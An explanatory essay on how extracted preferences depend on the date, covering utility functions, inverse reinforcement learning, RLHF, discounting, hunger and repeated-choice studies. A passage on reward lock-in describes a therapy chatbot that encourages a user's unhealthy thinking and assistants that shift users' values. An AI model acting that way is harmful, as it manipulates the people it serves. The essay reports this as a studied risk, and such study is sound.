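# Preference extraction from agents whose preferences change: why the result depends on the date

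## What does it mean to extract preferences, and where does the date come in?

Preference extraction is the task of finding out what an agent, usually a person, wants and writing it down in a form that someone else, or a machine, can act on. Economists do it to predict what people will buy. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, do it because a system can hardly serve a person's wishes without some description of them. But wishes change, so the same method applied to the same person can give one description in January and another in March, with nothing in either to show which is right.

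### Preferences and utility functions

In this literature, a preference is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". Someone who likes curry has a preference in this sense only if they like it more than something else, such as pasta.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If Nadia likes curry best, then pasta, then soup, the numbers 10, 6 and 0 represent her ranking, and 3, 2 and 1 represent it equally well. For any such function to exist, her preferences have to be complete (given any two dishes, she prefers one or is indifferent between them) and transitive (if she prefers curry to pasta and pasta to soup, she prefers curry to soup). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues,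 2024) cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and concludes that a utility function is at best an approximation of what someone prefers.

A ranking also leaves out how much Nadia prefers one dish to another. The standard way to measure this uses gambles. Frank Ramsey pioneered the method, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944. If we set curry at 10 and soup at 0, we can offer Nadia a choice between pasta for certain and a ticket that yields curry with probability p and soup otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.6, pasta gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Differences on this scale are meaningful, so we can say that the gap between soup and pasta is one and a half times the gap between pasta and curry.

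Machine learning researchers mostly use a reward function, which scores each step of a system's behaviour. The value of a whole course of action is the sum of its steps' scores. This makes computation easier but makes some preferences harder to express. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of wanting to keep a promise, which a step-by-step score captures badly unless the description of each step includes what the person promised earlier.

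### Ways of extracting them

An extraction procedure is any method that uses an agent's answers, choices or internal states to describe what the agent wants. The simplest is to ask the agent. Philosophers disagree about whether an answer is just another piece of behaviour, like a purchase, or a person's report on their own mind (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On either view, the form of the question matters. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People also favour a medical treatment more when it is described by its survival rate than by the equivalent mortality rate. The paper concludes that eliciting preferences affects how they form, so a questionnaire may partly create the preferences it records.

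A pairwise comparison asks only which of two options the person prefers. To get from a pile of such choices to numbers, an analyst needs a model of how people err. The usual one in AI, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of each choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility). For two options A and B this gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows they pick the better one more reliably. With β = 1 and a utility gap of 1, they pick it about 73% of the time. The analyst looks for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst cannot tell from the choices alone whether the person has a strong preference or a high β.

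In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches what the agent does and infers which goals would explain it, without asking the agent questions. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, use a record of the situations the agent met and the actions it took, and a known model of how actions change the environment. They give each candidate reward function a prior probability, calculate how likely the recorded actions would be if the agent were pursuing that reward imperfectly, and update by Bayes' rule to get a probability distribution over reward functions. They report accurate results even when agents acted suboptimally for their own goals, although they assume that the agent comes close to the optimum.

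Chatbot developers rely heavily on reward models, which are networks that predict how people would score an output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of outputs, and engineers train a reward model on the comparisons, then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A variant called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Despite the methods' names, it isn't obvious whose preferences they extract. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that annotators mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, in which case the data describe a standard for good answers rather than what any particular user wants.

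One could also try to read preferences from internal states, such as brain activity, instead of from behaviour. Neuroimaging studies that Kanwal and Tran cite found lasting changes in the brain's representations of value after people made difficult choices, so the brain does seem to hold some information about preferences, and that information also changes. Nobody can yet read a whole utility function from a brain, and economists who regard preferences as only patterns in choice would deny that the brain contains one.

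### The missing t

All of these procedures happen at some time, and a full description of any of them has to include it:

E(agent, t) = u

Preference extraction can be written as E(agent, t) = u, where E is the extraction procedure, t is the time of the questioning, observation or scan, and u is the resulting utility function. Most published methods drop the t and write E(agent) = u, which is harmless only if the agent's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) calls this the static-preference assumption and finds it throughout existing alignment techniques, which model a person with a single unchanging reward function.

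The date can vanish even from a formula that has a t in it. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis define the agent's utility at time t as

U_t = Σ γ^k r_k, summed over all steps k from t onwards,

where r_k is the reward at step k and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The t marks only where the sum begins. The rewards come from one function of situation and action, and that function has no date. Suppose the agent spends the first half of the record seeking out gold and the second half, in the same situations, avoiding it. An observer using this method has one reward function with which to explain both halves, and has to put the conflict down to noise in the agent's choices.

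In RLHF and direct preference optimisation, t is the date when the annotators did their work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, observe that the deployed model optimises against a snapshot from that date while the user and the world keep changing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly notes that alignment methods generally collect human feedback in a single episode. Tomašev and colleagues add that personalised assistants can also treat preferences as fixed, though less visibly, when they infer a user's present preferences and adopt those as the target.

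Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the assumption of fixed preferences reasonable when a system interacts with people over relatively short timescales, and much of the practical success of these methods comes from narrow tasks of that sort. Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption by replacing the single reward function R with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate an event. The same event can then score 5 under Monday's θ and −2 under Friday's. An ideal E(agent, t) returns the R_θ for the person's state at t, but the notation doesn't specify which θ we should use to score an event.

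### When two answers count as the same

Different numbers can represent the same preferences. Suppose an analyst gets 10, 6 and 0 for Nadia's curry, pasta and soup in January, and 40, 32 and 20 in March. Her preferences haven't changed, because each March number is twice the January number plus 20, and gambles are ranked the same way under both sets. The ticket with a 60% chance of curry and a 40% chance of soup now has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 32, the same as pasta, so Nadia is still indifferent between them.

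Two utility functions u and v express the same preferences when there are numbers a and b, with a greater than zero, such that

v(x) = a × u(x) + b for every outcome x.

Rescaling doesn't change which gamble ranks higher, because the expected value of a × u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. The multiplier a must be positive, since a negative one would reverse the ranking. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Preserving only the order of the outcomes isn't enough to preserve preferences between gambles. If the analyst finds 10, 9 and 0 in May, curry still beats pasta and pasta still beats soup, but Nadia now wants a 90% chance of curry, with soup otherwise, before she will give up pasta for the gamble.

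An extraction procedure is date-invariant for an agent if its results on any two dates pass this test. For all dates t and t′, in other words, there are numbers a > 0 and b such that

E(agent, t′) = a × E(agent, t) + b.

An analyst who has only rankings can use the weaker version, which requires the same order on both dates. Both versions need descriptions that refer to the same outcome on both dates, such as "curry on 12 June" rather than "curry tomorrow". Passing the test doesn't prove that a procedure is good, because one that ignores the agent and returns 10, 6 and 0 for everybody also passes.

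### Three dates in one dinner order

The date when a preference is extracted can differ from the date of the outcome it concerns. Nadia will attend a dinner on 12 June, and the caterer needs her order a week ahead. On 5 June, intending to eat lightly, she orders the soup. On the evening of the dinner, she is tired and hungry and would much rather have the curry.

The extraction date is 5 June, when she fills in the form. The outcome date is 12 June, when she lives with the result. The target date is the time whose preferences the caterer is trying to satisfy, and the form does not settle it. The caterer may want to serve what Nadia preferred when she ordered or what she will prefer at the table. Changing the caterer's question moves the dates around:

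| What the caterer does | Extraction date | Target date | Outcome date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records her present wish on the form and serves that | 5 June | 5 June | 12 June |
| Asks on the form what she will feel like on the night | 5 June | 12 June | 12 June |
| Asks her at the table | 12 June | 12 June | 12 June |
| Asks the next morning which dish she wishes she had eaten | 13 June | 13 June | 12 June |

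The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a preference held at one time can concern events at another, so the target date and the outcome date can differ. On 5 June, Nadia already has a preference about a meal on 12 June. But to answer the form's question about what she will feel like eating on the night, she has to make a forecast, which can be wrong even if she answers honestly.

Better forecasting would help if the caterer aims at her wishes of 12 June and misjudges them a week early. But a caterer who knows both sets of wishes exactly still has to choose a dish, and better measurement won't help with that choice. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who for the sake of her health tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant may have understood both instructions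 correctly, but without a target date it can't determine which one to follow.

Someone could stipulate the date for which preferences are extracted, as the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong does in his proposal for synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function. If that date were 5 June, a flawless procedure would return the person's preferences on 5 June whether someone ran it that afternoon or in December. The result would still depend on which date was chosen.

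### Why the stakes grow with the system

A waiter can ignore the differences between the three dates because the meal comes minutes after the order and the dates nearly coincide. A diner who has changed her mind can say so, and a mistake leads at worst to a disappointing dinner.

A system that acts for someone over years has no such protection. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward model from a user, Charlie, at the start and then train the chatbot to maximise long-run reward under that model. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the time, the chatbot is likely to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them on his own. They use the term reward lock-in for the general effect, in which the system holds the person to the preferences they had when it learned them. A more capable system can shape more of Charlie's later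 life to fit his earlier preferences.

Tomašev and colleagues put a version of this into equations. Each simulated user has an assistant that carries a model of the user's values and performs delegated tasks according to that model. At every step the model moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The user's values move a fraction α towards the model, because the assistant influences the user, and a fraction w towards whatever values suit present conditions. If conditions drift at a steady speed v, a single user ends up trailing behind them by

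v × (α + λ) / (λ × w).

At the simulations' default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 times the drift per step. If the assistant has no influence (α = 0), the lag is 20 times the drift per step. This lag exists even though the assistant constantly re-extracts preferences. As λ approaches zero, the case of a model learned once and never updated, the lag grows without limit. Users in the simulations also took longer to recover from a sudden change in conditions when the assistant had more influence.

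The harms in these results follow partly from the model's assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues define a user's success as closeness to the values that current conditions favour, and they assume the assistant's influence on the user instead of measuring it. They do cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, but how strong this influence is over years of use is unknown.

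## Why would the same procedure return different preferences on different days?

Preferences can shift with or without an AI assistant's influence. Nadia's dinner orders might differ from one date to the next because the meal is closer, she is hungrier, the caterer words the question differently, she has tried more of the menu, or her values have changed. They might also differ because she likes variety and the caterer has watched her for only one evening. In some of these cases, each day's answer follows from something that stays fixed, and a procedure that recorded the fixed part would return the same result on any date. In other cases, there may be nothing fixed to find, and better measurement only gives a more accurate picture of her preferences on each date.

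### A reward draws near

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. Suppose an agent values a reward d days away at its size divided by (1 + d), and can have either 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 12. Its preference depends on when we ask:

| Day of the question | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 12 | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
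| 0 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/13 = 7.7 | 100 |
| 5 | 50/6 = 8.3 | 100/8 = 12.5 | 100 |
| 9 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/4 = 25 | neither |
| 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/3 = 33.3 | 50 |

The ranking flips at day 9, although the agent has learned nothing new and neither reward has changed in size. On day 0, the two extra days raise the divisor only slightly, from 11 to 13, but on day 10 they triple it, from 1 to 3.

In its general form, hyperbolic discounting divides a reward's value by (1 + kd), where d is the delay and k is larger for a more impatient agent. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates it with an agent that takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. According to behavioural research cited in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse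 and Abate, 2024), hyperbolic discounting fits human choices better than the exponential discounting that most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes.

An exponential discounter multiplies a reward's value by a fixed number γ for each day of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 50 on day 10 and a reward of 100 on day 12 are worth 17.4 and 28.2 on day 0, and 50 and 81 on day 10. The larger reward is worth 1.62 times as much as the smaller one on both days, because the ratio is always 2γ². A less patient agent with γ = 0.6 prefers the smaller reward on every day up to day 10, so impatience alone doesn't produce a reversal.

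*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) shows which discounters keep to their plans. A person chooses at date τ how to spread consumption over time, and gives consumption at date t a weight λ(t − τ) that depends on how far off it is. As τ moves forward, the person keeps to the original plan only if the new weights are a constant multiple of the old ones. This multiple is the number a from the test for date-invariance, and it exists only when λ(t) = k^t for some constant k (not the k of the hyperbola), which is exponential discounting. Between day 0 and day 10, an exponential discounter multiplies the value of both rewards by the same amount, while the hyperbolic agent multiplies the value of the 50 by 11 and the value of the 100 by 4.3, so no single a works.

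Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If the weight he gives it depends on how far away the day is, that weight will probably rise as the day approaches, and he may abandon plans he made in the spring. If he values it highly because that day is his birthday, the weight stays the same, so a special date doesn't by itself make his preferences change.

The sizes of the rewards and the discount rule stay fixed when a hyperbolic agent's preference reverses. A procedure that returned both would give the same description on day 0 and day 10 and would predict both answers, but it wouldn't determine which reward to deliver. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difficulty with an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, working out one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. With the discount rule from the table,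 the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home for 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, working out is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. An agent that sticks to its first plan buys the membership and works out. One that doesn't foresee its change of mind buys the membership and then goes home, and one that does foresee it never buys. All three have the same rewards and the same discount rule, and none of them unambiguously acts best.

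One approach is to separate an agent's underlying rewards from its discounting and act on those rewards. Evans and colleagues took a step towards this with a simulated agent that ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Their model, which allowed for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without time-inconsistency inferred a preference for the doughnuts. However, Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly all environments of the kind they study, many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited observations, and that some of these functions imply different best actions under a different discount rule.

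Strotz also asked which date's wishes should count, using the example of someone who sets up an irrevocable trust and then tries to revoke it. He thought the ethical questions were basically unanswered and perhaps unanswerable. In practice, he would have let people bind themselves to choices among distant dates, as long as the commitment didn't begin for a couple of years. He worried about choices in which one of the satisfactions would come soon. Applied to days instead of years, his reasoning supports using the answer given on day 0.

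### Hunger and other passing states

Bodily and emotional states also change answers. Economists represent this with state-dependent utility, written u(c, s), where c is what a person consumes and s is the state they are in. Bushong (2024), in the lecture slides *Choice over Time*, gives the examples of pie, which is worth more to someone hungry, and a coat, which is worth more to someone cold. Suppose curry is worth 10 to Nadia when she is hungry and 4 when she is full, while soup is worth 7 either way. She will choose curry on days when she is hungry and soup on days when she is full, although u stays the same. A caterer who writes down only her choices has no record of s, but one who also records her state could work out the whole function after seeing her both hungry and full.

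If the caterer asks ahead of time, Nadia has to predict her tastes in a state she isn't in. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) presents evidence from several domains that people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they actually will. People generally know which way their tastes will move but underestimate how far. If Nadia is full when she orders, she may expect hunger to raise the value of curry from 4 to 6 when it will really rise to 10. She then orders soup in good faith, although she will want curry that evening.

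In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested this with snacks. Participants chose between fruit and junk food that they would receive a week later, at a time of day when they would be either hungry or full. Their appetite when they chose affected what they picked. Read and van Leeuwen hold that the relevant preferences are those the person will have when the consequences arrive, so the target date is the outcome date. That seems right for someone who has misjudged their appetite. It is less convincing for someone like Alice, who expected to ask for unhealthy food later and so told her assistant to refuse.

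Hunger can also make people less willing to wait for rewards. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested 50 people twice, once after they had eaten and once after a ten-hour fast. In hypothetical choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, the median delay at which chocolate lost half its value fell from 35 days when participants had eaten to 3 days when they were hungry. At those medians, ten bars in a week are worth about eight bars today to someone who has eaten and three to someone who has fasted. Hunger also made participants discount money and song downloads more steeply, although the effect was smaller and song downloads can't relieve hunger. So a questionnaire about savings might give different results before and after breakfast.

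The evidence is mixed, though. A later review that covers the experiment is titled *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, and Skrynka and Vincent themselves cite one study in which hungry people discounted money less than others did.

The idea that a fixed preference underlies changing choices is most plausible for temporary states that an observer can record, such as hunger. It fits habits less well. A person who has got used to restaurant meals is in a different state and may want more of them. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people who form habits and underestimate the effect will, over time, spend more and save less than they planned. To an observer, this looks like a hyperbolic discounter breaking a plan, but it happens because people mispredict how their habits will change what they want.

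### Answers that the question helps to make

Discounting and hunger affect preferences that exist before anyone asks about them, but for some questions there may be no such preference. People give different answers when a survey changes the order or wording of its questions. If they were recalling stored answers, they would give the same answers whether they were asked about A or B first. Kanwal and Tran review some recent models that borrow mathematics in which the order of measurements matters, and that treat an answer as becoming definite only when somebody asks.

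You probably had no view until now on whether Neanderthals would deserve human rights if explorers found a living tribe of them. Stuart Armstrong uses this example in his post *one step hypotheticals*, which proposes learning people's values from their first reactions to such questions. A one-step hypothetical is a brief prompt, such as a friend's question or an email, that makes a person consider a situation and judge one version of it better than another. Armstrong imagines mapping every possible prompt to the judgement it would produce. He expects the map to contain contradictions, because reactions depend on the prompt's phrasing and timing, but he also expects the pattern of contradictions to be informative.

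Nobody could draw up this map by asking every question, because each one may change the answers to the rest. Armstrong wants an AI system to estimate the map instead, and he restricts it to the first prompt in a short period, before the questioning has changed the person. A reader of the post asked whether a hypothetical reveals a hidden preference or forces a choice that the person will later defend to stay consistent. Armstrong replied that it was a bit of both. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019), he thinks a system could ask someone one or two real questions about a violin before their attitude to it changed and tainted the later answers. One commenter wondered whether the first answers might be the tainted ones, since people usually understand a subject better after thinking about it.

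Choosing can also change preferences, because people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. So a person's answers may well settle if a questioner keeps asking, but that wouldn't show that they held the final preference at the start. Someone with no earlier preference on the question about Neanderthals may still have broader values that limit what they would say.

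### Finding out what you like

Some preferences seem to change because people learn about themselves. Suppose Nadia has never eaten oysters, and thinks there is a 30% chance that she would love them (a value of 10) and a 70% chance that she would dislike them (a value of 2). Their expected value to her is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so in January she orders pasta, which she knows is worth 6. In February she tries an oyster and loves it, and in March she orders oysters. If oysters would have been worth 10 to her all along, her estimate of their value has changed but her tastes have not. A procedure that modelled her beliefs separately from her tastes could report the same utility function in January and March.

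The same problem affects ratings of chatbots. Someone who asks for advice on a difficult conversation with their manager may like the answer when they read it but think much less of it after following it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback collected straight after an exchange may give too much weight to surface qualities and too little to results that appear only later. The person may have wanted good advice on both dates but been unable to recognise it on the first. Later feedback is more informative here, although the person's mood or circumstances may also have changed by then.

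It isn't always clear that a person already had a taste to discover. Kanwal and Tran draw on a tradition, including the philosopher John Dewey and the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which people form their goals by acting and adjusting to what happens. For example, someone might dislike olives at first and love them after the tenth try. They may have needed ten olives to learn what they like, or eating the olives may have changed their taste. Both explanations predict the same ten reactions, but only the first involves a fixed underlying preference for olives.

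### Values that change for good

Preferences caused by hunger are temporary, but someone who cares mainly about status at 16 and mainly about their family at 60 is unlikely to change back. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, adolescents tend to give more weight to novelty, social approval and short-term rewards, while older adults tend to give more to emotional stability and close relationships. If the person understands the options at both ages and still ranks them differently, there may be no fixed preference for the procedure to recover, and each result can be accurate for its date.

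Survey results for a whole population can also shift because the people in it change. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their core values under the conditions of their early lives, and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. A survey that draws a fresh sample of adults every twenty years could then return different results even if no adult ever changed their mind.

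Lasting changes in behaviour don't always reflect changes in what a person wants. Strotz thought most people start out overvaluing the near future and later learn to plan consistently. He suggested that this training changes how some people discount the future, while others only learn to act consistently and still splurge occasionally because they keep their old tastes. Someone who watched both kinds of people during a month without splurges might well record the same preferences for each. In its kidney allocation experiment, *Moral Change or Noise?* found that choices repeated over several days did not show why participants had changed them, and it proposes asking people for their reasons too.

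Asking someone in advance what they will value doesn't help much. Armstrong's post *models of preferences in distant situations* considers a person who might end up poor. They can predict what they would want in poverty, perhaps correctly, but their preferences will change if they become poor. Armstrong is also reluctant to call those later preferences their real ones, because they don't have them now and may never have them. Those preferences could also depend on whether the person became poor through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment.

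Some apparent changes of value come from a fixed meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. In *conditional meta preferences*, Armstrong observes that many people want to adopt a philosophical position if someone gives them a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if it leads to disasters. Someone who gives up a cause after a disaster may have had the same meta-preference all along, and the disaster met its condition.

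### Apples today, oranges tomorrow

Tastes can also be conditional. In *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* (2019), Armstrong suggests that he might want apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or might want oranges only because he has been eating apples and is bored with them. Either rule can stay the same for years while the fruit he wants changes every few days. A procedure applied to his behaviour on Tuesday would return a preference for apples, and on Saturday it would return a preference for oranges. Neither result would describe his whole preference, because each covers only one case of the rule.

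A direct question can also fail. In Armstrong's example, he wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes he will still want apples. If a system asks him now which fruit to bring tomorrow, he will honestly say apples, and it will bring the wrong one. Rewording the question won't fix this, because his prediction itself is wrong. Projection bias would produce this kind of mistake. If the system also asked him tomorrow, he would say oranges. Armstrong therefore regards the case as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over a period rather than at a single moment.

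Armstrong limits the argument to practice because, in theory, examining him at a single moment could be enough. If he holds the meta-preference "I want to be able to follow my different tastes at different times", a system could learn that today and later bring him whatever he turned out to want, even if he had predicted his tastes badly. But the system would have to find that meta-preference first. A reader who commented on Armstrong's post suspected that a fair amount of the real inconsistency in human desires lies in such meta-preferences. The reader thought a wish to follow one's whims, including those one can't explain, was very common, and hadn't seen anyone model it well.

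The result also depends on how long the observer watches. Suppose the observer sees someone choose apples from Monday to Friday and an orange on Saturday, then leaves that night. These choices fit both a taste for oranges at weekends and a taste for an orange after every five apples. Sunday's choice would distinguish the two, since we would expect another orange under the first and an apple under the second. In *one step hypotheticals*, Armstrong suggests a window of about a week, which would include that Sunday but miss a preference that changes with the seasons. A window of several years would cover the seasons, but in that time the person might learn new tastes or change their values.

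One commenter on *one step hypotheticals* pointed out that preferring an apple today and an orange tomorrow seems to break the requirement that a person can't prefer each of two things to the other. Adding circumstances to the description removes the contradiction. The commenter agreed that this was sensible but doubted that it was enough for AI alignment, because people don't ordinarily think of preferences that way and Armstrong had needed to write a post to make the point. The commenter therefore saw the change as neutral evidence for the theory. Adding too much is also a risk. If the circumstances include the entire history of the universe, any sequence of choices counts as following a fixed preference, so the preference can't be used to predict the next choice in the way that "oranges at weekends" predicts next Saturday's.

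### Waiting and asking again

The easiest remedies are to ask closer to the outcome and to ask more than once. They work well for some causes of the variation and hardly at all for others.

| Cause | What shifts | Would waiting or asking again help? |
|---|---|---|
| Time-inconsistent discounting | The relative weight of two rewards as the earlier one gets close | No. Waiting turns an answer of 100 into an answer of 50 without showing which to follow |
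| Bodily or emotional state | The state the person is in when they answer | Yes, if they answer in the state they will be in at the outcome and would want that state to decide |
| Answers constructed by the question | The considerations that the wording and order bring to mind | Partly. New wordings show how far the answer depends on the question, but repetition may also harden a first guess |
| Learning one's own tastes | The person's estimate of how much they will like something | Yes, once they have tried it. Waiting without trying it teaches them nothing |
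| Lasting change of values | The ranking itself | It reveals the new values but doesn't settle whether the old or the new ones should count |
| Conditional preferences seen too briefly | The circumstances, while the rule stays the same | Yes, if the questions or observations cover enough different circumstances |

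## How much do people's answers shift when they are asked again?

Several groups of researchers have asked the same people the same question on more than one date. Choices about when to receive money barely changed, but most people who had planned to eat fruit took chocolate, crisps or nuts when the snack arrived. Moral judgements, plans for tedious work and wishes about medical care also changed, but the amounts are harder to compare because each study measures change differently.

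### Who should get the kidney?

*Moral Change or Noise?* reports an experiment in which members of the public chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

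The researchers asked people to complete five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients and took about 22 minutes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled to make the pairs harder to remember. Someone who finished all five sessions therefore judged each of these six pairs ten times.

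The six pairs varied in difficulty. In one of the easiest, patient A stood to gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but B did better on all seven other features. In a harder pair, A had waited seven years and B three, and A was a normal weight while B was underweight. But B had two children while A had none, and B's chance of rejection was 2% compared with 5% for A. In the hardest pairs, each patient did better on four features.

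Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid responses in at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. The results describe those 404, who may have been more patient or careful than the people who left.

For each repeated pair, the researchers identified the patient that a participant chose most often and calculated

response stability = times the participant chose that patient / times the participant saw the pair.

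Someone who picks A eight times out of ten scores 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

Two answers from the same person will disagree more often than you might expect from these figures. If someone picks A eight times and B twice, 16 of the 45 possible pairs of their answers conflict, which is 36%. A developer who asks each person once gets only one of the ten answers and can't tell whether it is the usual one.

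Each session showed the repeated pairs twice, so the measure mixes changes of mind within minutes with changes over days, and the date isn't responsible for all of the inconsistency. Random error alone could produce the whole range. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person whose utilities never change gives their less common answer 6% of the time when the utility gap between the two patients is 2.75, and 20% of the time when it is 1.4.

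The researchers argue that the instability isn't just random noise, because it was higher when a participant found the pair difficult, weighed more features or took longer to answer. They measure difficulty by how close the two patients' scores are under the participant's own estimated weights. The difficulty result is weak evidence for their argument, since someone with fixed preferences who makes random errors would also change their answers most often when the scores are close.

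### Did the preferences change, or only the answers?

A second measure looks at the pattern behind the answers. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's 60 answers from each session, then ran the models on 10,000 random pairs of patients to see how often two sessions' models agreed. They corrected for luck with

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

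If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. Two models whose weights differ only by a positive multiplier agree on every pair and score 1, so the score is a graded version of the test for date-invariance.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was only −0.12. A model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise, so two models of the same participant would disagree somewhat even if the participant's preferences hadn't changed. But that imprecision shouldn't grow with the time between sessions, so the decline in stability is better evidence of changing preferences than the disagreement itself.

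The researchers then split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Responses | Fitted models | Participants | What happened across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They also simplified, but began by weighing more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept weighing many features in much the same way |
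| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept weighing many features but changed how much each one counted |

A median split labels about half the sample unstable no matter how steady everyone is, so the 153 people in the last row don't show that 38% of the public has unstable moral preferences. The first row is perhaps more surprising, because even the steadiest participants changed over about a week, and most of them would have looked consistent to anyone who checked only their repeated answers.

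Participants with stable responses weren't better at describing how they answered, either. People who completed all five sessions scored the importance of each feature at the end. The stable group's scores matched their fitted models less closely, probably because they used few features but reported that many mattered. The difference between groups was borderline statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared rankings instead of scores.

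### What instability does to a trained model

To measure the effect on AI, the researchers trained neural networks on each participant's answers and tested them on answers held back from training. The networks made 16 more wrong predictions per hundred for people with unstable responses and models than for people with stable ones. A version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, trained on everyone's pooled answers narrowed that gap to 5 per hundred, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

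Better training could not eliminate all of the error. If someone gives their usual answer to a pair 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will still be wrong 20% of the time. The error rate therefore reflects both what the model failed to learn and how inconsistently the participant answered.

Models also became less accurate as their training data aged. The researchers trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones. In the least stable group, errors rose with the number of comparisons since training for networks trained on the first, third or fourth session. Errors also rose for those trained on the second, but the increase was just short of statistical significance.

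For networks trained on the first session, their regression estimates an initial error of about 24% for the least stable group and 14% for the most stable. After another 240 comparisons, equivalent to four more sessions, the fitted errors are about 31% and 17%. The rise for the most stable group is less certain, because another type of network trained on the same session showed no rise for that group.

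These results come from lay people judging invented patients, and transplant doctors judging real ones might behave differently. The study was also short. For participants who completed five sessions, the first and last were about 201 hours (just over eight days) apart on average, and the longest gaps were about two weeks. *Moral Change or Noise?* notes that preferences might change more over longer periods.

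### When the moment arrives

The kidney experiment didn't deliberately change anything about the participants between sessions, but other studies follow people into a situation they had previously only imagined. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked women about pain and anaesthesia before, during and after childbirth. About a month before labour, and in early labour, they preferred to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain, and a month after the birth they had shifted back.

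A questionnaire given only before and after the birth would have made the women's preference look stable, because their answers at those two calm times matched. Their answers were different at the time when they would actually receive the anaesthetic. Matching answers on two extraction dates therefore don't guarantee that people would answer the same way on the dates in between.

Labour both puts the woman in pain and makes the decision immediate. The snack experiment by Read and van Leeuwen separates the effect of a change in someone's state from the effect of the outcome getting closer. A week after the advance choice, the researchers returned to the 200 participants, who worked in Amsterdam and didn't know they were in an experiment, and let them choose again. Each choice took place either just after lunch, when people were full, or late in the afternoon, when they were hungry.

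The final column below follows from the reported numbers of people who switched, so its figures are approximate:

| State when choosing ahead | State a week later | Chose junk food ahead | Chose junk food on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

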